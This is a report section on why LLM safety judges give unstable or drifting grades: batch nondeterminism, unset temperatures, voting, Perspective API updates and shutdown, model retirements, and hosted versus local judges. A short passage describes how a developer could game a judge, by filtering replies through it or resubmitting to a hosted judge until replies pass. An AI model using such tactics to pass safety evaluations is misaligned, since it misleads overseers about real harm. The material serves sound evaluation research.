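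Suppose the judge grades the toaster reply on a busy server, and the logit for "3" is 0.1 higher than the logit for "4". An hour later the server is quiet and the rounding is different, which lowers the logit for "3" by 0.06 and raises the logit for "4" by the same amount. Now "4" leads by 0.02, so greedy decoding picks it and the reply fails. The same shift would not change the grade of a reply whose two logits were 5 apart.

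A judge that writes an explanation before its grade has more chances to vary between runs, since one changed word affects everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Later differences produced the other versions, and the most common text appeared only 78 times.

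Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the new version took 55, or 42 after some improvements. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the same method for SGLang, another program for running models. Customers of a hosted judge can't install either version themselves, so they depend on the provider to accept the slower speed.

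### A safety test that left the temperature unset

Some tests do not turn off even the intended randomness. In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released the code for aisev, a free program that implements its safety-testing guides (Japan AISI, 2026). Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that aisev called its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices. The provider therefore used its default temperature of 1.0 without warning.

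When Tamba repeated the same test, the grades for replies near the pass mark changed between pass and fail. Over 20 runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, close to an even split. A single run would have given a definite verdict, with no sign that the next run might reverse it.

Setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts more consistent but didn't stop them from changing. Tamba made 690 calls to models of three sizes from two providers, using five combinations of settings. With greedy decoding, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed. The sample is small, and verdicts on borderline items are the most likely to change, so the result doesn't mean that a judge will give inconsistent verdicts on 14% to 29% of ordinary responses. If a set of 200 responses contained seven items like these and two were unstable, they could move the defect rate by at most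 one percentage point. At a temperature of 1, with all seven unstable, the limit would be 3.5 points.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the effect of temperature on a broader set of questions. Two OpenAI judges repeatedly compared pairs of good responses to 29 questions. At a temperature of 1, with 50 runs per question, 13.3% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. At temperature 0, with ten runs per question, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Response order may explain some of these differences, because Yagubyan varied which response came first, and order can sway a judge that compares pairs.

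Some newer models no longer let testers set the temperature. Tamba notes that these include Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says that it ignores any temperature sent to Opus 4.7. On Amazon's Bedrock service, requests that set a temperature for the model returned an error, according to a bug report titled *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. A tester who sees that error can learn that the setting no longer works, but one using OpenRouter could report a temperature of 0 in good faith when the model had used something else.

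The settings in Microsoft's .NET tutorial for Foundry's safety service don't include a temperature, so customers can only check whether scores vary by sending the same response several times and comparing the results.

### A hundred requests, sent twice

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, did this on a larger scale, although their judge was not grading safety. Each request asked the judge to rank ten attempted solutions to an arithmetic problem from best to worst. They sent 100 requests to a hosted Qwen model and sent them again a day later, after checking that every byte was the same.

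The judge returned exactly the same ranking for 78 of the 100 requests. Zhu and Zhang had decided beforehand that they needed 99. An ordinary check of the logs would have found nothing wrong, because every request had arrived, every reply was in the right format, and the model name and other details recorded with the replies hadn't changed.

The researchers initially called this disagreement overnight drift, which suggested that the provider had changed something between the two days. To test this, they sent the same 100 requests in five separate rounds on each of two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between rounds on the same day and 0.800 between rounds on different days, so the judge was almost as unstable within an afternoon as it was overnight. A second experiment over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810, although same-day agreement ranged from 0.78 to 0.825 depending on the day. Nothing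 the researchers recorded in advance identified the worst day, so a tester can't plan to run the judge on a more consistent day.

Changing provider didn't help much either. Median same-day agreement was 0.88 for a DeepSeek model, 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 0.78 for Qwen and 0.74 for a small Mistral model. These figures measure only how well each judge agreed with itself, so the DeepSeek model may not have been the best judge of arithmetic.

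Two of the providers also returned a "fingerprint", a code that is supposed to identify the system behind a reply. DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint stayed the same. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day, and replies with matching fingerprints agreed slightly less often (0.854) than replies with different ones (0.884).

How bad the instability looks depends on how one measures it. For the original 100 pairs of rankings, Zhu and Zhang give three figures:

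| What has to match | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ranking of ten solutions | 78 of 100 | 0.78 |
| The solution in first place | 95 of 100 | 0.95 |
| The order of each pair of solutions | 4,436 of 4,500 | 0.986 |

Ten solutions form 45 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, the two rankings no longer match exactly, but 44 of the 45 pairs are still in the same order. Half of the 22 changed rankings had only one such swap. A researcher who chose the measure of agreement after seeing the results could describe the same judge as unreliable or as nearly perfect. Zhu and Zhang had committed to the strictest measure in advance.

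None of the three figures shows how often a safety judge would change a pass to a fail. A safety judge usually grades one response at a time, and a change in the grade affects the verdict only if it crosses the threshold. The whole-ranking figure is probably too pessimistic for that task because each ranking request has 45 chances to go wrong.

The arithmetic task also produced an unusual number of near-ties, which Zhu and Zhang attribute to the design of their experiment. In an earlier experiment, a judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions was right. Its estimates typically changed by less than 0.01 on a second run, but rankings based on them had a median correlation of only 0.40, because the closest two solutions in a set were typically about 0.0000000003 apart. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was often no difference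 for the judge to find. A safety test made up mostly of plain refusals and plain compliance should have far fewer near-ties, though a test made up of office jokes may have many.

Zhu and Zhang also ran a downloadable judge on a server they controlled, with batch-invariant kernels switched on. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time when the server was otherwise idle and 10.75% of the time when it was also handling eight other streams of requests, an 8.4-fold increase. These figures exclude replies with malformed rankings. If those count as disagreements, the rate rises from 7.2% to 17%, or about 2.4-fold.

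If the kernels had removed every effect of batch size, as they did for Thinking Machines Lab, the rankings should have been identical under both conditions. Something in this setup evidently still depended on load, but the experiment didn't identify what. It shows that load can produce as much instability as Zhu and Zhang saw on hosted services. They don't claim that load is the cause there, because they tested one model on one type of graphics card and couldn't look inside the providers' systems.

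### Individual grades and the total

A defect rate can stay almost the same while many of the grades change, because replies that go from pass to fail are offset by others that go from fail to pass. Suppose the office assistant's 200 replies include eight that the judge always fails, 182 that it always passes and ten that it fails half the time. On average, five replies will get different grades in two runs. The defect rate will average 6.5%, and in 98% of runs it will be between 5% and 8%.

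That range is tolerable for a general impression of the assistant, but it can matter when a company compares the score with a limit. If the company releases the assistant only when its defect rate is 7% or lower, about one run in six will block the release, even if the replies and the judge stay the same. The company could also rerun the test until the assistant passes. If two of the replies that always passed always failed instead, the average defect rate would rise to 7.5%, and the assistant would pass a single run 38% of the time. If the company allowed up to three runs and stopped at the first pass, the assistant would pass 76% of the time.

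In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) studied the difference between grades and totals on three public leaderboards, which rank AI systems by the quality of their answers. Ayyagari works at Google and accessed all four judges through Google's cloud service. Each judge graded everything ten times at temperature 0, with the model version unchanged.

On one leaderboard, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini's changes were concentrated in a minority of comparisons, where its verdict changed about 40% of the time. Gemini still put the same systems in the top three, the top five and every other top group in all ten runs. With the two Claude Sonnet judges, two runs of the same judge put different systems in the top three or top five about half the time.

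A test's choice of requests may cause more uncertainty than the judge's inconsistent grading. Ayyagari found that four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems on Gemini's leaderboards were too small to be reliable, mainly because each leaderboard used a limited sample of questions. The same is true of the office assistant. Regrading the same 200 replies changes the defect rate with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Drawing 200 new requests of the same kind each time would raise that to about 1.7 points, with only a fifth of the variance coming from the judge. The company would then do better to spend money on adding requests than on regrading the old ones.

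Generating new replies adds noise because the assistant being tested also chooses its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeatedly sent harmful requests to small models, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. The models' decisions to refuse or comply changed in 7.8% of cases on average at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A company that generates new replies for every run can't tell whether the assistant or the judge has changed. To measure the judge alone, it has to save one set of replies and grade the same set again.

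### What repeated grading can fix

One remedy for random variation in grades is to grade each response several times and take the majority verdict. This works very well if the judge gives one verdict much more often than any other. The table shows how often the majority would differ from the judge's most common verdict, assuming independent runs.

| Number of runs | Judge departs from its usual verdict 10% of the time | 40% of the time | 50% of the time |
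|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 29% | 50% |
| 51 | Almost 0% | About 7% | 50% |

Running the judge three times removes most of the noise from the grades for the first kind of reply. The second kind needs dozens of runs. No number of runs will settle the grade for the third kind, because the judge has no usual verdict on those replies.

Yagubyan's results follow this pattern. A single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average. Three runs were enough for about 90% agreement, and 11 for 95%. On the harder half of the questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. Yagubyan recommends running the judge a few times on every item, then many more times on the items where its grades vary. For the office assistant, three runs on all 200 replies and 20 more on ten doubtful ones would take 800 calls,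 compared with 4,600 for 23 runs on every reply.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that a changed verdict may not be a fault. If the two possible answers have almost equal logits, the judge is in effect rating the responses as about equally safe, and the changing verdicts reveal this. They recommend repeating the test and averaging the results. For the toaster reply, "the judge failed this in 11 of 20 runs" is more informative than "fail", and the company can use such counts to decide which replies a person should read.

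Two teams using the same judge on the same replies could report different defect rates if one averages the grades from repeated runs and the other takes the majority grade for each reply. Suppose a set of 200 replies includes ten that the judge fails 30% of the time. Averaging many runs adds three failures to the total, or 1.5 percentage points. Taking the majority grade adds none, because each of the ten passes in most runs.

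Repetition also can't create a distinction that the judge doesn't make. Zhu and Zhang simulated up to 500 repeated judgements of each of the near-tied arithmetic solutions, which would have taken 748,000 calls. In all 500 simulations, the rankings failed to reach their standard of stability. Repetition worked much better in a different simulation, based on the rankings of ten solutions, where two combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time when each used three runs and 98% when each used five. That simulation modelled the noise as swaps between neighbours in the ranking, which averaging handles more easily than exact ties.

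Voting cannot correct errors that recur on every run. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 32 of the assistant's 200 replies are demeaning, and that the judge always passes the 20 of these that are sarcastic. On each run, it catches each of the other 12 with 90% probability and wrongly fails each of ten harmless replies with 30% probability.

| | One run | Majority of seven runs |
|---|---|---|
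| True defect rate | 16% | 16% |
| Average score | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Standard deviation between repeated tests | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Average error | 9.1 points too low | 9.4 points too low |

Voting makes the score steadier but slightly less accurate, because it removes most of the false alarms that had been offsetting a little of the missed sarcasm. A company that looked only at the smaller spread would trust the score from voting more, although it is further from the true value.

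Real judges make stable errors too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called its behaviour unsafe on the first run and on three reruns, which seems wrong. It changed its verdict to safe only when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception clause to the front of the policy in its instructions. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts came from clear cases like this one, with rewordings that shouldn't have mattered. The paper treats these figures as upper limits, because moving a clause may change which duty seems most important.

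Yagubyan found similar limits to voting. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. The two OpenAI judges reached different majority verdicts on seven of the 29 questions. Some of these were close calls that might have changed anyway, but running one judge 50 times with one set of instructions would not have revealed the other differences.

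Each run also has to produce a new grade. Microsoft's .NET tools reuse stored grades, so a tester who forgets this could grade a reply seven times and get seven copies of the first grade. Zhu and Zhang advise testers to choose the number of runs and the rule for combining them before they start, and to keep every result. Their judge's grades varied as much within a day as between days, so a tester can measure this kind of noise with runs done in one afternoon.

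## What happens to scores when the service changes or closes

Repeating a test over an afternoon shows how much a judge's grades vary at random, but not how they will change when the provider replaces the judge. The best record of such changes comes from Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is. Jigsaw launched it in 2017, retrained it without always telling users, and plans to close it at the end of 2026.

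### A toxicity classifier that became a standard

Perspective is a classifier, not a language-model judge. It doesn't follow a rubric or explain its scores. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as toxicity, insult and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers often count a text as toxic if its toxicity score is above 0.5.

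Jigsaw built the service for the comment sections of newspapers and other sites. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021 and promised to keep retraining its models. Around that time, its engineers noticed sudden jumps in traffic. OODA Loop's *Google’s Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI* (2023) attributes these jumps to AI companies, which wanted scores for millions or billions of texts that their language models had written.

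People who used Perspective depended on it much as people depend on a hosted judge. If the company changes the model, nobody outside can run the old version to compare the scores. A tester who writes the rubric for a language-model judge has more control, but a new model may apply the same rubric differently.

### The same texts, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of Perspective's updates by rescoring old texts. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split in two. Testers give a language model the first half of a sentence (the prompt) and score the model's continuation. The set's creators had scored all the original text with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023.

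| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average toxicity of original continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although the words were the same. (The paper gives the drop as 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" went from 0.87 to 0.01, and the opening of a sentence about arthropods went from 0.84 to 0.11. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic. The biggest increases among them were mostly for swearing that the older version had missed, such as "They have made assloads of animated shorts", which rose from 0.14 to 0.60. These are extreme cases, but they suggest that the newer version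 was better. Its scores were still not comparable with the old ones.

Pozzobon and colleagues then examined HELM, a public benchmark that adds new language models over time and had compared 37 by then. HELM scored each model's continuations when it added the model and kept those scores. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, the researchers rescored all the saved continuations.

HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of continuations that count as toxic. On this measure, 13 models' values and 24 places in the ranking changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. On a second measure, based on the most toxic continuation of each prompt, 18 values and 21 places changed.

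More models changed rank than changed score, because a model's rank also depends on the scores of other models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 10.1% both times but dropped from 31st to 34th as other models overtook it. The scores of recently added models didn't change, which suggests that the differences came from updates to Perspective rather than random variation.

Many models had nearly the same score, so a change of only 1.7 percentage points caused the jump of 12 places. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a company choosing among them would probably have made the same choice with either set of scores. Several of those models came from Cohere, where most of the researchers worked.

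### Why old and new scores don't mix

Tests based on RealToxicityPrompts usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many researchers score their model's continuations with the current version of Perspective but sort the prompts by the published scores, which came from an older version. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than they would if the same version had scored both the prompts and the continuations.

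When a newer version of the service reclassifies prompts, both the toxic and non-toxic groups can look worse even though every continuation keeps the same score. Suppose a test has ten prompts, four of them classified as toxic. The continuations of these four score 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, an average of 0.6, and the continuations of the six non-toxic prompts all score 0.2. If the newer version reclassifies as non-toxic the two prompts whose continuations scored 0.4, the average rises to 0.8 for toxic prompts and 0.25 for non-toxic prompts. A researcher who kept the old classification would still report 0.6 and 0.2.

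Copying scores from earlier papers causes a different problem. Researchers who develop a method for making a language model less toxic have to compare it with older methods, and the easiest way is to copy the older methods' scores from the papers that introduced them. Suppose an old method scored 40% when it came out. If Perspective has since become more lenient, a new method that works no better might score 30% today. The new paper would report a 10-point improvement that came entirely from the change in Perspective.

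Something like this may have happened with UDDIA, a method whose inventors took competing methods' scores from an earlier paper. They reported an expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts) of 33.2% for UDDIA. A few months later, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

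The scores of competing methods didn't all change by the same amount. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic than it had on publication, and DAPT, an older method, looked less toxic. Some of UDDIA's published advantage may therefore have come from comparing scores produced at different times.

The researchers recommend rescoring every text in a comparison, even those with published scores, and treating scores as outdated if the scored text isn't available. They also ask authors to publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring. Their study was possible only because other teams had published their outputs. The study's public data release, Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, includes the rescored HELM texts and HELM's original statistics, so others can check the comparison.

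### What researchers built on Perspective

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers tested the service against other classifiers or human labels in 83 of them, used it to evaluate language models in 61, to study online conversation in 50 and to filter language models' training text in 29. The remaining 18 were critiques.

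One of the harms they describe from this dependence is that researchers used toxicity scores to draw conclusions about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, all of which differ from toxicity. In one study of tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score for finding tweets that people had labelled uncivil was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold.

Researchers could also measure biases but not explain them. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Jigsaw didn't document who labelled the training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the gap came from the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw.

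Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the published documentation also left out. If the office assistant wrote a polite paragraph and then insulted Tom in the second, the whole reply could score as harmless. A tester who knew about the limit could have split long replies into pieces.

Using the same tool to filter training text and to grade the finished model can hide the tool's mistakes. Perspective wrongly flags African-American English and writing about LGBTQ people more often than other text. A developer who removes everything it flags will remove a lot of harmless writing of this kind, and the model will learn less from it. If the developer then grades the model with Perspective, the score won't reveal the loss, because a model that avoids the harmless text Perspective wrongly flags gets a better score.

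The survey counted uses of Perspective, so it doesn't show how many of the 241 papers reached a wrong conclusion. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than most companies do, including its own tests for bias. Less open services may have worse problems that nobody can document.

### The closing date, and what an archive can save

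Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will keep the service active until December 31, 2026, but won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. It explains that demand for a standalone tool has fallen as AI has improved. Hartmann and colleagues, who were still collecting scores in late August, give the same closing date. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines, and propose ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would control.

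A released dataset contains Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective returned scores for 95.7% of the 6,162,826 texts submitted between May 22 and August 28, 2026. Most of the failures were in languages that it doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record contains scores for six attributes, the time of the request and an identifier, but not the text. Users have to get the text from the original dataset, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

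The archive contains Perspective's scores for those texts from the summer of 2026. Even after the service closes, researchers can use it to check how closely a replacement's scores match Perspective's, or to measure how much Perspective's scores had changed since an earlier paper.

The archive can't provide scores for new text, such as the replies next year's office assistant writes, and Perspective will no longer be available to score them. Someone could train a new classifier to imitate the archived scores, but it would only approximate Perspective, probably poorly for text unlike anything in the 77 datasets.

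The archive also can't restore earlier versions. A paper from 2020 used a version of Perspective that had already disappeared when the archiving began. Perspective doesn't report a version number, so the time of each request is the closest substitute. If Jigsaw updated the model in, say, July 2026, the archive contains scores from two versions with no label to tell them apart.

### Aliases, snapshots and retirement

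Testers who use a language model as a judge usually have more control over the version, because they can choose a snapshot, such as `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, that the provider promises not to change. The provider can point an alias, such as `gpt-5-mini`, to a newer version of the model, so a report that gives only an alias may leave readers unsure which model did the grading.

Some services offer no such choice. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's free moderation service, which sorts text into 13 categories of harm. Its users call `omni-moderation-latest`, and OpenAI may change the model behind that name.

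Using a snapshot prevents this, but the servers can still cause random changes in grades. A snapshot also lasts only until the provider retires it. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would remain available after the dated version was shut down. OpenAI's schedule lists both for shutdown on the same day. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists the undated names among its recent retirements.

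The two companies give different amounts of notice. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* describes a recent case at Google.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Recent example | Requests after the shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on June 11, 2026, shutdown on December 11 | Refused |
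| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on September 30, 2026, retirement on November 30 | Fail with an error |
| Google | Not given by TecAdmin | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on November 2, 2026, shutdown on December 1 | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, which will shut down on January 14, 2027. These models don't look like specialised variants, and OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice in its schedule.

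*IndicSafe* used GPT-4o to grade responses, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used GPT-4o mini. After January 14, researchers won't be able to repeat that grading through OpenAI's standard API, though the company says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model. Foundry also used GPT-4o as its judge in April 2026. Microsoft runs that service itself, so OpenAI's schedule doesn't determine when the judge will change, but Microsoft is unlikely to keep a model from 2024 indefinitely.

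OpenAI recommends replacing all four models with GPT-6 Luna. A team that used GPT-4o as its judge and GPT-4.1 as an independent check would be checking GPT-6 Luna against itself if it followed this advice.

Anthropic says that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for "ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) for the long term and hopes to make old models public again. A retired Claude judge might therefore return, but testers can't rely on that.

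A tester who gets an error message at least knows that the judge has gone. Google's rerouting is riskier because a program set to use Gemini 2.5 Pro can keep running and receive grades from another model. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026), a test of how well language models keep to the point of view a user requests, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge. A team that reran the test through the Gemini API after December 1, 2026, without changing the model's name, could get different scores for the same answers and attribute the difference to the models under test. According to TecAdmin, some requests may fail anyway because the newer model rejects certain old settings.

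Settings and tools can disappear while the judge is still available. Anthropic's API version of October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. The researchers who ran claude-sonnet-4-6 at a temperature of 0 would need an older API version to repeat their test exactly. OpenAI plans to close its hosted evaluation tools and its feature for storing reusable prompts on November 30, 2026. A team that kept its only copy of a rubric there would have to move it before then.

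HELM is still the clearest documented case of a benchmark's scores changing because its judge changed. Comparisons as clear are hard to find for language-model judges, perhaps because they require saving the responses and running the new judge on them. But studies that used two judges on the same responses suggest the effect could be large. In the jailbreak comparison described earlier, changing the judge reversed the order of two Claude models. Those judges were very different kinds, so replacing a judge model with its successor would probably change scores less.

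### Joining two series of scores

A company that changes judges can keep its old results useful by having the old and new judges grade the same responses while both are available. OpenAI similarly advises customers to test both models on representative requests before they switch.

Suppose the company has saved 1,000 replies from its office assistant. The old judge flags 100 of them. The new judge flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 that the old judge passed. The defect rate is 10% with the old judge and 12.5% with the new one, and the 2.5-point difference must come from the judges, because the replies are identical.

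Using the same replies also makes the comparison more precise. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.6 points. It would be about 2.8 points if each judge had graded a separate random set of 1,000 replies, because some of the difference could then come from differences between the two sets.

The simplest way to get one continuous series of scores is to regrade all the old replies with the new judge. If the company has saved 200 replies from each of ten past versions of the assistant, this takes 2,000 calls, and the old scores are no longer needed. The company has to estimate a conversion between the old and new scores only if it has lost the old replies or has too many to grade again.

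One possible conversion is to add 2.5 points to every old score. Another uses what the new judge did with each of the old judge's verdicts. It confirmed 80% of the old flags and flagged 5% of the replies that had passed, so

$$\text{estimated new score} = 0.80 \times \text{old score} + 0.05 \times (1 - \text{old score})$$

The two conversions agree at the 10% level where the company compared the judges, but not elsewhere.

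| Old score | Adding 2.5 points | Using the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 32.5% | 27.5% |

At 30%, they differ on whether the new judge would be stricter or more lenient. The formula makes more sense because the new judge can drop old flags as well as add new ones. But it relies on the 80% and the 5% being the same for every version of the assistant, which is unlikely if the true defect rate changes a lot. When harm is rare, a larger share of the old judge's flags are false alarms, and the new judge will probably confirm fewer of them. The company should therefore compare the judges on replies from several versions, both good and bad.

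Applying a single correction to every model's score would have worked badly for HELM. The score of text-curie-001 fell by 1.7 points when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it. Subtracting 1.7 points from every model's score would have moved text-davinci-002 from 10.1% to 8.4%, roughly 18th place in the rescored table. Its rescored value was still 10.1%, in 34th place. HELM added models at different times, so its old scores may have come from several versions of Perspective, and each version would have needed its own correction.

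Moving the threshold can hide the change without undoing it. By design, half the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts originally scored 0.5 or more. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them, only about 25% did, but about 51% scored 0.25 or more. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would therefore almost exactly restore the old total, but not the old verdicts. A sentence like the one about the Indonesian football club would still pass, and some swearing that used to pass would now fail. A set of texts with more football or more swearing would need a different threshold.

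The company can't make the comparison if the old judge closes first. With 60 days' notice, a team that tests its assistant every three months might not run any tests before the closure. Saved grades can replace the old judge if the team also has the replies, since the new judge can grade those at any time. The Perspective archive could also be used this way if the original texts are still available.

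A conversion can also be misleading. Suppose Foundry's hate metric began to cover religion, and the company measured how much its defect rate rose on the saved replies. Those replies might contain almost no remarks about religion, because the old test wasn't designed to provoke them. The conversion would then show almost no difference, and it would badly underestimate the change for a later test that included prompts about religion. In that case the company should start a new series, mark the break on its chart, and publish both judges' scores for the replies they both graded.

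## Running the judge yourself or relying on a service

A strong reason to run a judge locally is that a team can keep the model file indefinitely and doesn't have to worry about a provider shutting the model down. Services also have advantages, and some of the hardest problems are the same either way.

### The case for a service

A hosted judge can be a model too large for most customers' machines, and the provider pays for its upkeep, which can take many people. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) says that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) from the industry non-profit MLCommons. A company that sells office software could hardly assign that many people to its own judge.

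It is less clear how much accuracy a service adds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the downloadable judges it tested did little better than chance on responses to attacks, but it didn't test hosted judges on those responses, and they might have performed poorly too.

A better argument for a service is that it scores everyone's systems with the same judge. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) compared five candidate judges for an early version of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, using 921 human-labelled items. The last column below applies the formula for a judge's expected score to a target system that is truly unsafe 10% of the time.

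| Candidate | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Expected score if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 29.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 18% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 23% |

If each company chose its own judge, equally safe products could score anywhere from 3% to 77%. MLCommons chose the first candidate and used it for every system.

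Companies could also get a common standard by downloading the same judge, but sharing only a list of harms would not be enough. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small local judge that uses AILuminate's public list of 12 hazards, partly to make it comparable with other judges on the same scale. But the five candidates in the table also used that list, and they disagreed greatly.

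A service can spare the customer's staff from reading harmful text, but so can a ready-made judge that they download. The worst of this reading is in training a judge. MLCommons hired two companies to label responses for this purpose, with three people reading each one (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). A customer who uses a finished judge, hosted or downloaded, avoids that work.

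The last argument for a service is that developers can't train against a judge they can't obtain. In the earlier example, the company's judge missed 20 sarcastic replies out of the office assistant's 200. The company could use the same judge to filter the assistant's replies, replacing everything it flags with a refusal. The score would fall to 0%, but 10% of the replies would still be demeaning.

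For this reason, MLCommons doesn't reveal which models AILuminate's judge uses, what data it trained them on or how it combines their verdicts. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the developers of the tested systems had no access to the judge and didn't know the prompts in advance.

Developers can still optimise for a hosted judge. Foundry's customers can't download its judge, but they can send it as many replies as they are willing to pay for and keep the ones that pass. To prevent this, a judge's owner has to limit how often developers can use it as well as hide the weights.

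### What local control gives, and what it leaves unsolved

A local judge keeps the same weights until its owner changes them, so the company can grade old and new replies with the same model. The company also knows exactly what instructions the judge received. If it publishes those instructions, the settings and the name of the model file, outsiders can repeat the grading without an account or the provider's permission. They may not need special hardware, since some small judges run on an ordinary processor.

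Local grading also keeps private data within the organization. A company that tests its assistant on real office conversations may not want to send employees' sick notes and pay disputes to another firm.

Running the judge yourself doesn't make its grades correct. If a judge can't recognise sarcasm, freezing its weights preserves that weakness. Owning the server doesn't remove random variation either. Zhu and Zhang found that a judge on their own machine became much less consistent when the machine was busy.

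A frozen judge also falls behind new slang and more capable systems. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, say that researchers have no established rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark, and often reuse old ones long after conditions have changed. Benchmarks generally lack the version numbers and out-of-date warnings that software libraries have. A provider that updates its judge at least deals with this problem, though this makes its scores harder to compare over time. Someone who runs a local judge has to notice that it is out of date, find a better one and compare the two.

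### Three designs

Several downloadable safety judges were in use in 2026. *RePolicy* (2026) tested models including IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, which judges text against criteria it receives as input, and Meta's Llama Guard 4. Its nine specialised judges did not all use the same request and answer format, so the study had to adapt the inputs and convert each judge's labels into safe or unsafe, which made the conversion part of the metric.

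*OpenGuardrails* (2025) presents a downloadable judge with a safety policy that users can configure. The judge returns a confidence score, and an administrator can set its sensitivity to high, medium or low. Two companies running the same weights could therefore report different defect rates for the same replies.

AILuminate combines several models into one private judge. Some are open safety judges that MLCommons trained further, and others are general models with specially written instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) also used a group of judges, calibrated against human labels.

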